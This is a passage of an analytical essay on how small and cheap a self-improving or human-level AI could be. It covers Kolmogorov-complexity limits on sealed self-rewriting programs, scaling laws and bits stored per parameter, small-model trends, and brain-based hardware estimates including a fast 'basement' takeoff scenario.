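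Legg proved a further limit, closely related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent formal system has a complexity threshold, probably around 1,000 bits, and for any level above it, nobody can prove within the system that a given predictor learns every sequence up to that level. He concluded that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. A self-improving AI would then have to spend time and computing power on tests. Legg's theorem does not rule out proofs of narrower claims, such as that a rewritten routine gives the same answers in half the steps.

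### What a sealed program can gain

Matt Mahoney, who works on data compression, applied the same mathematics to self-improvement in 2008. In his model, a program P<sub>1</sub> outputs a program P<sub>2</sub>, which outputs P<sub>3</sub>, and so on, without outside input. All the programs pursue the same goal, and each eventually does better at it than the one before. Yampolskiy reports Mahoney's conclusion that the programs' complexity grows by no more than about log n over n rewrites.

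The bound follows from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. To specify P<sub>n</sub>, one doesn't have to write out its code. It is enough to give P<sub>1</sub>, the number n and a fixed instruction to run the current program, replace it with its output and continue until reaching the nth program. Therefore

K(P<sub>n</sub>) ≤ K(P<sub>1</sub>) + K(n) + c.

Written in binary, n takes about log<sub>2</sub> n bits. The encoding must also mark where the number ends, and with the code Legg uses, the total is at most log<sub>2</sub> n + 2 log<sub>2</sub> log<sub>2</sub> n + 1 bits. This is about 30 bits for a million rewrites and 41 bits for a billion. Apart from the constant, a sealed program could therefore rewrite itself a billion times and gain less information than a six-letter word takes up as ordinary text.

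A machine can output a machine more complex than itself, though people sometimes make the stronger claim that this is impossible. *Is there a model for RSI?* (McCabe, 2008) quotes a counterexample from Peter de Blanc, in which a machine builds copies of itself but adds one to the model number each time. It has infinitely many different descendants, but only finitely many machines can be as simple as the first, so at some step a machine must build a more complex successor. The added complexity is in the model number, which accounts for the log n bits.

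Thomas McCabe thought the exact bound mattered little for AI, because complexity in this sense is not what makes a system useful. A billion identical PCs take only slightly more information to describe than one, but they can do vastly more work. Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* describes a program that simulates the evolution of 10<sup>44</sup> organisms and prints the winner. The winner can't be more complex than the program, because the program is itself a description of the winner. The winner could still be far more capable than the organisms at the start. Adding random errors to its genes would raise its complexity and probably ruin it.

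AlphaGo Zero is a real example. It used no human games, so its trained parameters follow almost entirely from the training code, the rules of Go and the random numbers used in training. If a short seed and a fixed formula generate those numbers, as is common, and the computers always do the arithmetic in the same order, the parameters have a Kolmogorov complexity no greater than the length of a modest program. Yet the network went from playing at random to playing better than any human. During training, the program worked out consequences of the rules and stored them in a form it could use quickly.

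A program can also make itself faster without gaining any information. A fast sorting routine produces the same output as a slow one, and its description need not be more complex. If an AI ran the same reasoning a thousand times faster, it could complete a thousand times as much research in the same time, and Mahoney's bound would still hold.

The bound does limit what a sealed program can know about the particular world it is in. If the melting point of a new alloy depends on facts that the program's initial code and data don't contain, the program can't get them by rewriting itself. Somebody has to take a measurement or provide a reference book. This may slow self-improvement when the missing facts come from long experiments, but it matters much less for mathematics or for programming problems that the system can check internally.

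Mahoney's model also excludes most of what AI developers do. In the exchange *A model of RSI* (2008), he defined self-improvement as using only information available at the start, and he explicitly left out machine learning, human education and evolution. He conceded that in his formal model a program that rewrites itself is no different from an ordinary program that would get a better result with more time. A language model that reads new papers and runs experiments continually receives outside information, so the log n limit does not apply to it.

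### Whether evolution would have found a tiny seed

None of these theorems gives a minimum length for a seed AI. John von Neumann thought that machines that build other machines have a critical size, below which their products get simpler and above which the products can become more complex with each generation. In the passage Yampolskiy quotes, von Neumann doesn't say what that size is. Yampolskiy writes that the minimum for a seed AI is also unknown, and that if it were very small, a brute-force search might find a seed AI.

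Evolution gives one reason to think the seed must be longer than a few hundred bytes. An enormous number of short genetic sequences have appeared over billions of years. If a sequence that short could start open-ended self-improvement, it would probably have arisen already and the results would be obvious, but nothing of the kind has happened.

But a few hundred bytes allow far more possibilities than evolution could have tried. A string of 100 bytes is 800 bits long, so there are 2<sup>800</sup> such strings, or about 7 × 10<sup>240</sup>. One estimate of the number of organisms that have ever lived on Earth is 10<sup>44</sup>, which is about 2<sup>146</sup>. If each had tested a different string, they could have covered all strings of up to only 18 bytes. If each had tested a million different strings, the limit would be about 20 bytes.

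Evolution gets much further than this when every small step is useful, because selection keeps each gain while chance produces the next. A seed that works only when every bit is correct can't be built up this way. Two-way radio would help many animals, but as far as anyone knows it never evolved, probably because neither a transmitter nor a receiver is useful until another animal has the other. A very short seed might be isolated in the same way, and programmers would then also have trouble finding it without a theory to guide their search.

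The calculation would change if many different strings could serve as a seed. If one in every 2<sup>140</sup> worked, 2<sup>146</sup> random trials would produce about 64 seeds on average. Nobody knows the actual proportion, which also depends on the machine that runs the code. A sequence that would be a seed on a modern computer might do nothing in a bacterium, so evolution could have produced it many times without any effect.

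How short the program can be also depends on how fast it must work. A few lines of code are enough to generate every possible program in order and run them all in turn. This code would eventually run a self-improving AI, if one can exist as a program at all, so it would technically count as a very short seed. But it might have to go through up to 2<sup>800</sup> candidates to find a 100-byte AI, so the takeoff would be extremely slow.

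## How many parameters a capable model needs

A short program can start a system that learns, but the system needs somewhere to store what it learns. A language model stores it in its parameters, which hold facts such as capital cities and dates of birth, as well as grammar, vocabulary and procedures for tasks like adding two numbers or following an instruction. A larger model can store more. A small model runs out of room and tends to keep whatever reduces prediction errors most often, so it retains common words and facts about famous people but loses rare words and facts about obscure people.

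These contents aren't stored in cleanly separate parts of the network. Researchers have traced particular facts to the feed-forward layers, which work a little like a lookup table. A pattern in the text activates certain units, and these make an associated word more likely. But in *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained networks without feed-forward layers and found that the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, stored about as much after long training.

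### Size and data in the scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as the model and its training data grow. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. It is the average, over all tokens in the text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text, because most sentences can continue in more than one way. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too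 little text. Hoffmann's team estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, α at 0.34, B at 410.7 and β at 0.28. With α at 0.34, ten times as many parameters divide the second term by about 2.2.

For developers with ten times as much compute, Kaplan's team recommended making the model about five times larger and not quite doubling the training text, while Hoffmann's team recommended multiplying both by about three. To test this, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about as much compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and beat it on almost every test, which showed that the largest models of that period were bigger than they needed to be.

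A developer can train a still smaller model for longer. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Hoffmann's formula gives almost the same loss for this model as for Chinchilla.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Cost of limited size | Cost of limited text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
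| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 0.175 | 0.084 | 1.95 |
| 2.9 billion | unlimited | 0.247 | 0 | 1.94 |

The 8-billion-parameter model takes about a fifth more arithmetic to train but is a ninth of the size. By this formula, no amount of text would bring a model with fewer than 2.9 billion parameters down to a loss of 1.94, so the last row is roughly a minimum. That minimum applies only to the design and the kind of text that Hoffmann's team used, and the lower rows extrapolate the formula well beyond the models it was fitted to. Better text or a better architecture would change the constants. Loss is an average over all tokens, so two models with the same loss can have different strengths, and scores on a particular task may rise much less smoothly than the loss falls.

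### How much one parameter can store

Allen-Zhu and Li measured storage directly, using invented facts. They generated up to 20 million imaginary people and gave each a gender, date of birth, birthplace, university, subject and employer, chosen at random from fixed lists. There are about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> possible combinations, so one person's details amount to 47.6 bits. They turned the details into short biographies with varied wording, trained GPT-2-type networks on them, and calculated from each network's accuracy how many bits it must have stored.

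Allen-Zhu and Li found that networks stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, at sizes from 1 million to 500 million parameters and in almost every shape and design they tried. Reaching that level took about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training, while 100 exposures gave about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits each made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced storage to 0.7 bits per parameter. This is a reason to suspect that the heavily compressed versions of Mistral Large 4 have lost some knowledge, though newer compression methods may preserve more than the one Allen-Zhu and Li used.

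Morris and colleagues trained networks on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. They measured how much a model had memorised of a string by how much shorter the string's shortest description became with the model available, a measure close to Kolmogorov complexity. As they trained a network on more and more strings, the total it had memorised rose and then levelled off, on average at about 3.5 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters. Using 32-bit parameters raised the average only to 3.8, so most of the extra precision did not hold extra information.

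The figure depends on what the network has to store. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which small transformers memorised random labels and stored at most about 0.78 bits per parameter. In all three experiments, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the parameter count. Allen-Zhu and Li's figures are probably the best guide to how much knowledge a model can store and use in answers, because their networks learned facts from varied sentences and could then answer questions about them.

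With these figures one can estimate the parameters that a given body of facts would need.

| Body of facts | Bits | Parameters at 2 bits each | Parameters at 1 bit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and details of 10 million imaginary people | 516 million | 258 million | 516 million |
| What one brain learns, by the SL4 mailing-list estimate of 2008 | 1 billion | 500 million | 1 billion |
| English Wikipedia and English textbooks | under 14 billion | under 7 billion | under 14 billion |
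| The same kinds of details for 8 billion people, without names | 381 billion | 190 billion | 381 billion |

The second row is a rough guess, and the third rests only on Allen-Zhu and Li's belief that the 20.5 billion words of Wikipedia and textbooks contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise all the facts in Wikidata, a public database.

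Real training is also much messier than these experiments. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of useless text with one part of useful text, a network that had seen each useful fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the useless text. When they put a marker in front of the useful passages, much as a web address shows where a page comes from, it stored about half as much. A model trained on the open web may therefore need many times more parameters than the table suggests, partly because of poor data.

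A mixture-of-experts model seems to store facts across all its experts, including those that are idle for a given token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a model with 32 experts that used 8.8 per cent of its parameters at a time, and it stored only 1.3 times less than an ordinary network of the same total size. Mistral Large 4's capacity for facts should therefore be closer to that of a trillion-parameter model than to that of a 52-billion-parameter one.

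### Smaller models with the same scores

Small models now score much higher on standard tests than they used to. Google's PaLM, released in 2022, had 540 billion parameters and scored 69 per cent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 school and professional subjects. Two years later, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini got the same score with 3.8 billion parameters, 142 times fewer.

In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the general trend. They trained small reference models of six sizes, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and used them to estimate how scores on five tests would rise with more parameters. A model's effective size is the number of parameters a reference model trained on a trillion tokens would need to match its score. Its density is its effective size divided by its actual size. A 2-billion-parameter model that does as well as a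 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

"Densing Law of LLMs" reports that among 29 models with public weights, the highest density, a measure of capability per parameter, doubled about every 3.3 months. One of the paper's examples is MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, which matched or beat Mistral-7B from the previous September with about a third of the parameters.

If this rate held for two years, the size needed for a given score would fall by a factor of about 150, close to the drop from PaLM to Phi-3-mini. But starting from PaLM exaggerates the drop. Chinchilla came out the same spring and scored within two points of PaLM with 70 billion parameters, and the drop from Chinchilla to Phi-3-mini is only 18-fold. The law also mixes several kinds of progress. Because the reference design gets a trillion training tokens, a model that gets fifteen trillion counts as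 denser even if nothing else about it is better. The largest effective sizes are extrapolations from far smaller models, and test questions that leak into training data raise scores without raising ability.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) reports that a 2026 model with 7 billion parameters matches a 2023 model with 70 billion on MMLU. This tenfold drop in about three years is large, but far smaller than the nearly 2,000-fold drop that Xiao's trend would give. Li also found that, for models of a fixed size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 percentage points a month.

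### Knowledge shrinks less than reasoning

Bojie Li's main result is that the memory needed to store obscure facts has not shrunk in the same way. He wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty, mostly about facts such as the founding years of museums or the work of little-known computer scientists. Nobody can work out these answers from general principles. A founding year might be any of about 500 plausible years, so storing it takes about 9 bits, however capable the model is.

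He put the questions to 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase added about 16 percentage points to the score, and size alone accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in scores. For mixtures of experts, the total number of parameters predicted scores better than the active number, as one would expect from Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment. Even the 1.6-trillion-parameter model could not reliably name both the field of a researcher with 10 to 50 citations and one real piece of their work.

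He then looked at how scores changed with release date. If factual memory had followed the densing law, scores at a fixed size would have risen by about 15 points a year. They rose by about 1.6 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Letting a model reason at length before answering added 2.3 points on average but nothing on the most obscure questions.

The way he chose the questions exaggerates the link with size. He tested them on six models from small to large and dropped those that a less capable model answered correctly and a more capable one did not, so the remaining questions were bound to favour bigger models. But SimpleQA, an independent test of short factual questions, also showed almost no improvement at fixed size, although he had scores for only ten models. The result is also compatible with the densing law, because Xiao and colleagues used tests of mathematics,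 programming and reasoning as well as knowledge.

Bojie Li also uses the scores to estimate undisclosed model sizes, but these estimates deserve much less confidence. *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, disputed the scoring method behind an earlier claim that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Li's later estimate is 4.7 trillion, with a 90 per cent range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. A model that often declines to answer looks smaller than it is, which is probably why the estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is only 236 billion.

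### A puzzle solver with 7 million parameters

The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced in *Less is More* (2025), solves some reasoning puzzles with about 7 million parameters, a hundred-thousandth as many as a model with 700 billion. The puzzles come from ARC-AGI, a series of tests in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and must apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the model solved 45 per cent of the puzzles in the first version and 8 per cent of those in the harder second version.

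It does this by using the same small network many times. The model stores the puzzle x, its current answer y and a set of working notes z, all as numbers. The network first updates z several times, using x, y and the old z, and then updates y from y and z. The whole procedure can repeat up to 16 times, so later rounds can correct early mistakes. An ordinary language model uses each active parameter about once per token, but this model uses every parameter repeatedly. The extra computation partly substitutes for the additional parameters of a larger network.

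An earlier model of this type, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, used two separate networks and 27 million parameters. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) reports that it scored 40.3 per cent on the first version of the test, ahead of many commercial language models of the time. Replacing the two networks with one improved the result and removed most of the parameters.

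The Tiny Recursive Model can't read a sentence or write a program. It was trained only on grid puzzles, including the worked examples that come with the test puzzles. At 2 bits per parameter it could store 14 million bits of facts, enough for fewer than 300,000 of Allen-Zhu and Li's imaginary people. Its score drops from 45 to 8 per cent on harder puzzles of the same kind, which also suggests that its skill does not extend far. The model is good evidence that one narrow kind of reasoning can fit into a tiny network, but weak evidence about how large a system must be to do AI research.

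### The case for a small cognitive core

Karpathy, who wrote nanoGPT, expects general reasoning to fit into a small model too. A LessWrong post, *andrej karpathy on llm cognitive deficits*, quotes him describing a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that sacrifices as much encyclopedic knowledge as possible for capability. He suggests in a podcast interview, cited in Gawronsky's *The Arrival of the Cognitive Core*, that in 20 years a model with a billion parameters might think much as a person does. When asked a factual question, it would detect that it lacked the fact and look it up. *A Technique of Pure Reason*, a forum post from a few weeks before Karpathy used the phrase "cognitive core", proposes a similar division between a model that specialises in reasoning and tools that supply the rest.

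The measurements above support part of this. If most parameters store facts, and facts are what resists compression, moving the facts into a database should make the model much smaller. Looking up a founding year takes a fraction of a second, and a database is easier to correct than a network.

Karpathy thinks too much memorized knowledge can even hurt a model's performance. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, he described writing nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every step of building a small chatbot. He had written his own routine to synchronize eight chips during training, but the AI coding assistants he tried kept suggesting the standard PyTorch tool, because nearly all the code they were trained on used it. These were large models, but a small one that had memorized less standard code might have handled his routine no better.

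A stronger objection is that knowledge and reasoning are hard to separate. A researcher who has never heard of a statistical trick won't think of searching for it. A model can easily look up the date of a battle, but solving a problem may depend on noticing that it resembles something from another field, and searching can't replace that. A cognitive core would therefore still need a great deal of knowledge, though perhaps little of the kind that Bojie Li tested.

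Long tasks are another difficulty. Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, writes that larger models stay coherent for longer on tasks that take many steps with tools. This is a commentator's judgement, but even a small difference in accuracy per step would matter. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and can't repair its mistakes, it completes 100 steps without an error 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent accuracy per step, that rises to 90 per cent.

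In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested models of different sizes on a long task that needs neither outside knowledge nor planning. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, and told it on every turn which words' numbers to add to a running total. Larger models kept the total right for many more turns, even when the smaller ones made no mistakes on a single turn. A short test can therefore make a small model look closer to a large one than it would be in days of research. The experiment used 2025 models on an artificial task, and a small model might do much better if it could check its own work or use a calculator.

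### The smallest model that anyone can find

So far, many of the best small models have come from large ones. In distillation, a small model, the student, learns to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Ordinary text contains only the token that came next, while a teacher can supply a probability for every possible token, or a full worked solution to a problem. Phi-3-mini's score came partly from training on text that larger models had written.

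In its January 2025 report on the reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek compared two ways of training the same 32-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems produced a version that solved 47 per cent of the problems on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American schools. Fine-tuning on solutions written by R1, which has 671 billion parameters, produced a version that solved 72.6 per cent. A 32-billion-parameter model was therefore large enough to reach the higher score, but that round of reinforcement learning alone did not achieve it.

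However, distillation does not always work well. Xiao and colleagues compared some compressed models with their originals and found that the compressed ones usually had lower density, meaning their ability had fallen proportionally more than their size. In the R1 case, the student was already thoroughly trained and only had to learn a new way of working. The storage measurements suggest why it is much harder to fit everything a large model can do into a smaller one.

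A small network that performs well can be hard to find. In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained small image-recognition networks, deleted the parameters closest to zero, and reset the rest to their initial random values. The smaller networks that remained often had less than a fifth of the original parameters, yet they learned to perform as well as the full ones. When the researchers gave them new random values instead, they learned more slowly and did worse. The full networks had contained good smaller ones from the start, but the researchers could identify them only after training the full networks.

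One explanation is that a large network contains far more possible sub-networks, so one of them is more likely to start in a good position. A large network also gives training more ways to reduce the error at each step, so training is less likely to get stuck. Once training has found a solution, much of the network may be unnecessary. Engineers have often shrunk trained networks tenfold with little loss of accuracy, and sometimes a hundredfold with a greater loss.

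The smallest model that could do AI research may therefore be far smaller than the smallest one anyone can produce. Trying every possibility is hopeless, because even a network the size of the Tiny Recursive Model, with 8 bits per parameter, has 2<sup>56,000,000</sup> possible settings. As with short programs, a working small model sets only an upper bound on the minimum size. The densing law describes how quickly developers are getting better at finding small models, but it is little guide to how small a model they will eventually find.

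The first system able to improve AI research substantially is likely to be larger than it needs to be, because it would have no stronger model to learn from. Its developers could then use it to train smaller successors, and the size needed for that level of ability might drop much faster. A group that can afford only small models might never have built the first such system, but could benefit once a larger group released the system's weights or sold access to its answers.

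Better training methods might also close the gap without a teacher. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* speculates that training models with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps, with learning rates that repeatedly rise to high values, could produce solutions that generalise much better and might permit very efficient networks. Nobody has shown that this works. No method can store arbitrary facts in fewer bits than they contain, so at 2 bits per parameter a model needs about 7 billion parameters to store 14 billion bits of facts. Researchers know of no comparable lower limit for reasoning.

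## How much hardware human-level AI needs

No one knows the minimum computing power that reasoning requires, so people who estimate the hardware for a human-level AI usually start from the human brain, the one existing system that can do all of a person's intellectual work. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts on how much computing power would be enough to match it, given the right software. He compares this to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which shows how many are enough, although another design might need far fewer.

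### From synapses to FLOP per second

A neuron sends electrical pulses, called spikes, down a long, branching fibre that meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. Each spike that reaches a synapse makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith multiplies the number of synapses by the rate at which spikes reach them and by the arithmetic needed to imitate the effect of one spike. One FLOP is enough to add that effect to a running total, and 100 FLOP allow for complications.

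| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP per second for the whole brain | 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>17</sup> |

Carlsmith allows a further 100 to a million FLOP per second per neuron for working out whether each of about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons fires, which again gives a range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second. He is less sure how much computation learning takes, but several models of it also fit the range. He thinks 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and he puts the chance of needing more than 10<sup>21</sup> at under 10 per cent.

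Another method estimates the computation needed to imitate a small piece of neural tissue, then scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina does about 10<sup>9</sup> calculations per second to detect edges and motion. The whole brain is 1,000 to a million times larger, depending on whether one compares weight, number of neurons or energy use, so it would need 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second. But the retina also does other things, such as anticipating motion. Neural networks that predict its output more fully use perhaps 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, which scales up to between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup> for the whole brain. Those networks may use much more computation than necessary, so Carlsmith gives the higher numbers little weight.

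Nvidia's B200, one of the chips that can run Mistral Large 4, performs about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. That is twice Carlsmith's central figure and a fiftieth of the top of his main range. If arithmetic were the only requirement, a human-level AI would need between a small fraction of one chip and about 50 chips. But the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku reached 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second in 2020, and nobody had a program that could use it to match a person.

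### Memory

A computer also has to store what the system has learned and read it quickly enough. The simplest estimate of the storage needed multiplies the number of synapses in the brain by the bits each one stores. In *Brain Efficiency*, the engineer Jacob Cannell puts this at roughly 5 bits per synapse, so 10<sup>14</sup> synapses could hold about 60 terabytes. Storing that much would take more than 300 B200s, each with about 190 gigabytes of memory.

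In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) thinks that what a brain knows takes up far less space than this. He first estimated 10 gigabytes, the amount a person would accumulate by permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years. Synapses do calculations as well as storing information, so the brain may need many copies of the same knowledge. For example, it probably has to learn edge detection separately for each small patch of the visual field, while an image-recognition network can use one set of parameters everywhere. Byrnes later raised his estimate to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word.

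Cannell objected that compressing the knowledge would increase the computation needed to use it. A compact network uses all its parameters for every answer, while the brain activates only a small part of a much larger network. Graphics chips handle such sparse wiring badly. He estimated that imitating this wiring would take about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, most of them wasted on multiplying by zero, and that a chip would have to read 10<sup>14</sup> bytes from memory every second.

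Byrnes replied that if the brain used its extra synapses to save arithmetic, it should need less arithmetic than a language model for similar work. By his estimate, the brain's language areas use about 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP in the third of a second that a thought might take, ten times as much as one forward and backward pass through GPT-3. The comparison is weak evidence because it depends on a guess that one such pass accomplishes about as much as one thought.

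### The case for one gaming computer

Byrnes gives a 75 per cent chance that a single gaming computer from January 2023 could run a human-level AI at human speed. The computer he has in mind has an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, which performs 8.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per second. He defines human-level as being as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, and his estimate allows about three years for people to make the software more efficient once the basic method is widely known.

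He estimates that the brain performs 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, which is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. He thinks human-level AI could need a hundred times less, because it wouldn't have to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. One programmer needed a 3-gigahertz computer to imitate the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, perfectly, though 25-megahertz computers had managed good enough imitations in the 1990s.

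Byrnes acknowledges that the factor of 100 is a guess. His revised memory estimate of 100 gigabytes also exceeds the 24 gigabytes on the card in his example. He argues that people use only a small part of what they know at any one moment, so an AI that worked the same way could keep most of its knowledge in the computer's slower main memory. Other forecasters expected far higher requirements. In early 2023, the median of 108 forecasts on the website Metaculus was that an AI would need 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second to match people five years after the first one did.

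Yudkowsky's estimate is much lower than Byrnes's. In an exchange that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky says that a superintelligence could probably write a human-level mind for a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, and that people might manage it on a 1995 home computer after a hundred or a thousand years. Byrnes knows of no written justification for these claims. A 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which he suspects is too little to store the knowledge a person uses, and the chip is too slow to work everything out as needed instead.

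Chess is a reason not to rule out very low estimates of the hardware needed. The AI researcher Paul Christiano points out that a program far smaller than an insect's brain can play chess much better than any person. He thinks a mind no larger than a crow's could conceivably do science better than people if it were designed for it. But success at chess or Go is limited evidence about how much hardware research needs.

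### A brain in a box in a basement

In 2025 Byrnes used his low hardware estimate to build a takeoff scenario in which a small group with a few chips creates a superintelligence, a "brain in a box in a basement". He doubts that language models will ever run large projects without human help, and expects somebody to find a different learning algorithm, closer to that of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The cortex has about 100 million similar units and grows from a short genome, so he thinks its learning algorithm must be fairly simple, although nobody has worked it out.

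In this scenario, the new system seems unimpressive until shortly before it becomes superintelligent. A language model gains much of its ability early by imitating human writing. Byrnes's system would have to work things out for itself, much as AlphaGo Zero did with Go, and few people would notice it until it did something that language models can't. He argues that its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems by then. Getting from there to superintelligence might take them up to 30 person-years. He estimates that the system would go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years or less.

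The takeoff would be fast even without recursive self-improvement. Human researchers would find the algorithm and do most of the work on it. An AI good at AI research would appear only near the end, when it could speed up the remaining work.

Byrnes expects training to need a thousand times less compute than language models did in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so the new system would take about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>. Ten data-centre chips sustaining 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second each could train it in 23 days, close to his guess of a couple of weeks. A single RTX 4090 would take more than seven years at the speed given above. A basement project would therefore need more than one gaming computer for training, but a small group could easily afford to rent ten chips.

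The weakest part of the scenario is the sudden arrival of the algorithm. The brain is evidence that efficient learning is possible, but little evidence of when anyone will reproduce it. Several newer network designs perform about as well as the transformer but not clearly better, so most of the gains may come from scale. An incomplete version of Byrnes's algorithm would probably also be useful, and larger companies would then start working on it. Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely arrive so abruptly, and he guesses that this one will arrive in 5 to 25 years.

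### How close the brain is to physical limits

Cannell thinks a sudden takeoff is unlikely because the brain is already efficient. If it were a million times less efficient than the best possible computer, hardware could keep improving long after AI matched people, and AI might fit decades of that progress into a short period. If the brain is close to the limit, most of the possible improvement will already have happened by the time hardware matches it. Yudkowsky believes the brain is far from the limit. Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* quotes him describing it as about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows.

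The thermodynamic limit, due to the physicist Rolf Landauer, is that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 0.02 electronvolts (eV). Cannell argues that conventional electronics needs closer to 1 eV to switch a bit reliably. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he assumes that the brain uses 10 watts for 10<sup>14</sup> synaptic operations per second, so each operation takes 10<sup>−13</sup> joules, or about 600,000 eV. A millionfold improvement in efficiency would leave less than 1 eV per operation. That is below his figure for switching a single bit, and a synaptic operation is closer to a multiplication.

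The writer DaemonicSigil answered in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that these are limits of present engineering. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information but none for moving it, and a machine could in principle recover some of the energy it uses to represent a bit, so multiplying two 8-bit numbers could take less than 0.32 eV. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert also expects signalling along nerve fibres to be very far from the theoretical limit. Cannell replied to DaemonicSigil that he meant conventional computers and that machines that recover energy may never be practical. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* gives the claim in this narrower form, that the brain is close to the best practical computer that runs on 10 watts.

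An AI doesn't have to run on 10 watts. Byrnes calculates that hardware using a thousand times as much power as a brain would cost about $2 an hour in electricity. A better algorithm could also reduce the number of operations a task takes, even on chips that use the same energy per operation. Cannell admits that his argument about software is "softer". He points out that evolution arrived at similar neural designs in several separate lineages and that deep learning then arrived at similar methods, so he doubts that a vastly better approach remains to be found. That is a reasonable guess, but it has much less support than his calculation about energy.

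### What the largest clusters are for

So far, developers have trained their most capable models on ever larger clusters of chips. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, and GPT-4 took over 60 times as much. In September 2026 the research institute Epoch AI put the largest operating AI data centre at about 946 megawatts. If each chip uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that is enough power for about 470,000 chips. If each chip were as fast as a B200, together they could perform roughly 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP per second, a million times Carlsmith's central estimate for one brain.

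The size of a company's cluster is a poor guide to what one copy of a model needs, because companies use their data centres to train models, run experiments and serve many customers at once. A single human-level AI may need only a tiny part of such a building. Cannell estimates that people think at a rate equivalent to about 10 tokens per second. Mistral Large 4 needs about 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per second to produce text that fast, which is a tenth of the lowest figure in Carlsmith's main range. Mistral Large 4 can't do everything a person can, so this doesn't prove that so little computing power is enough.

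Current models compare much less well with the brain on training compute and data. A brain running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second performs about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in thirty years, while training Mistral Large 4 took roughly 20 times that. A person processing 10 tokens per second gets through about 10 billion tokens in that time, while a large language model trains on trillions. If the brain has an efficiency advantage that developers could copy, the advantage is probably in how the brain learns.

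### How many doublings are left

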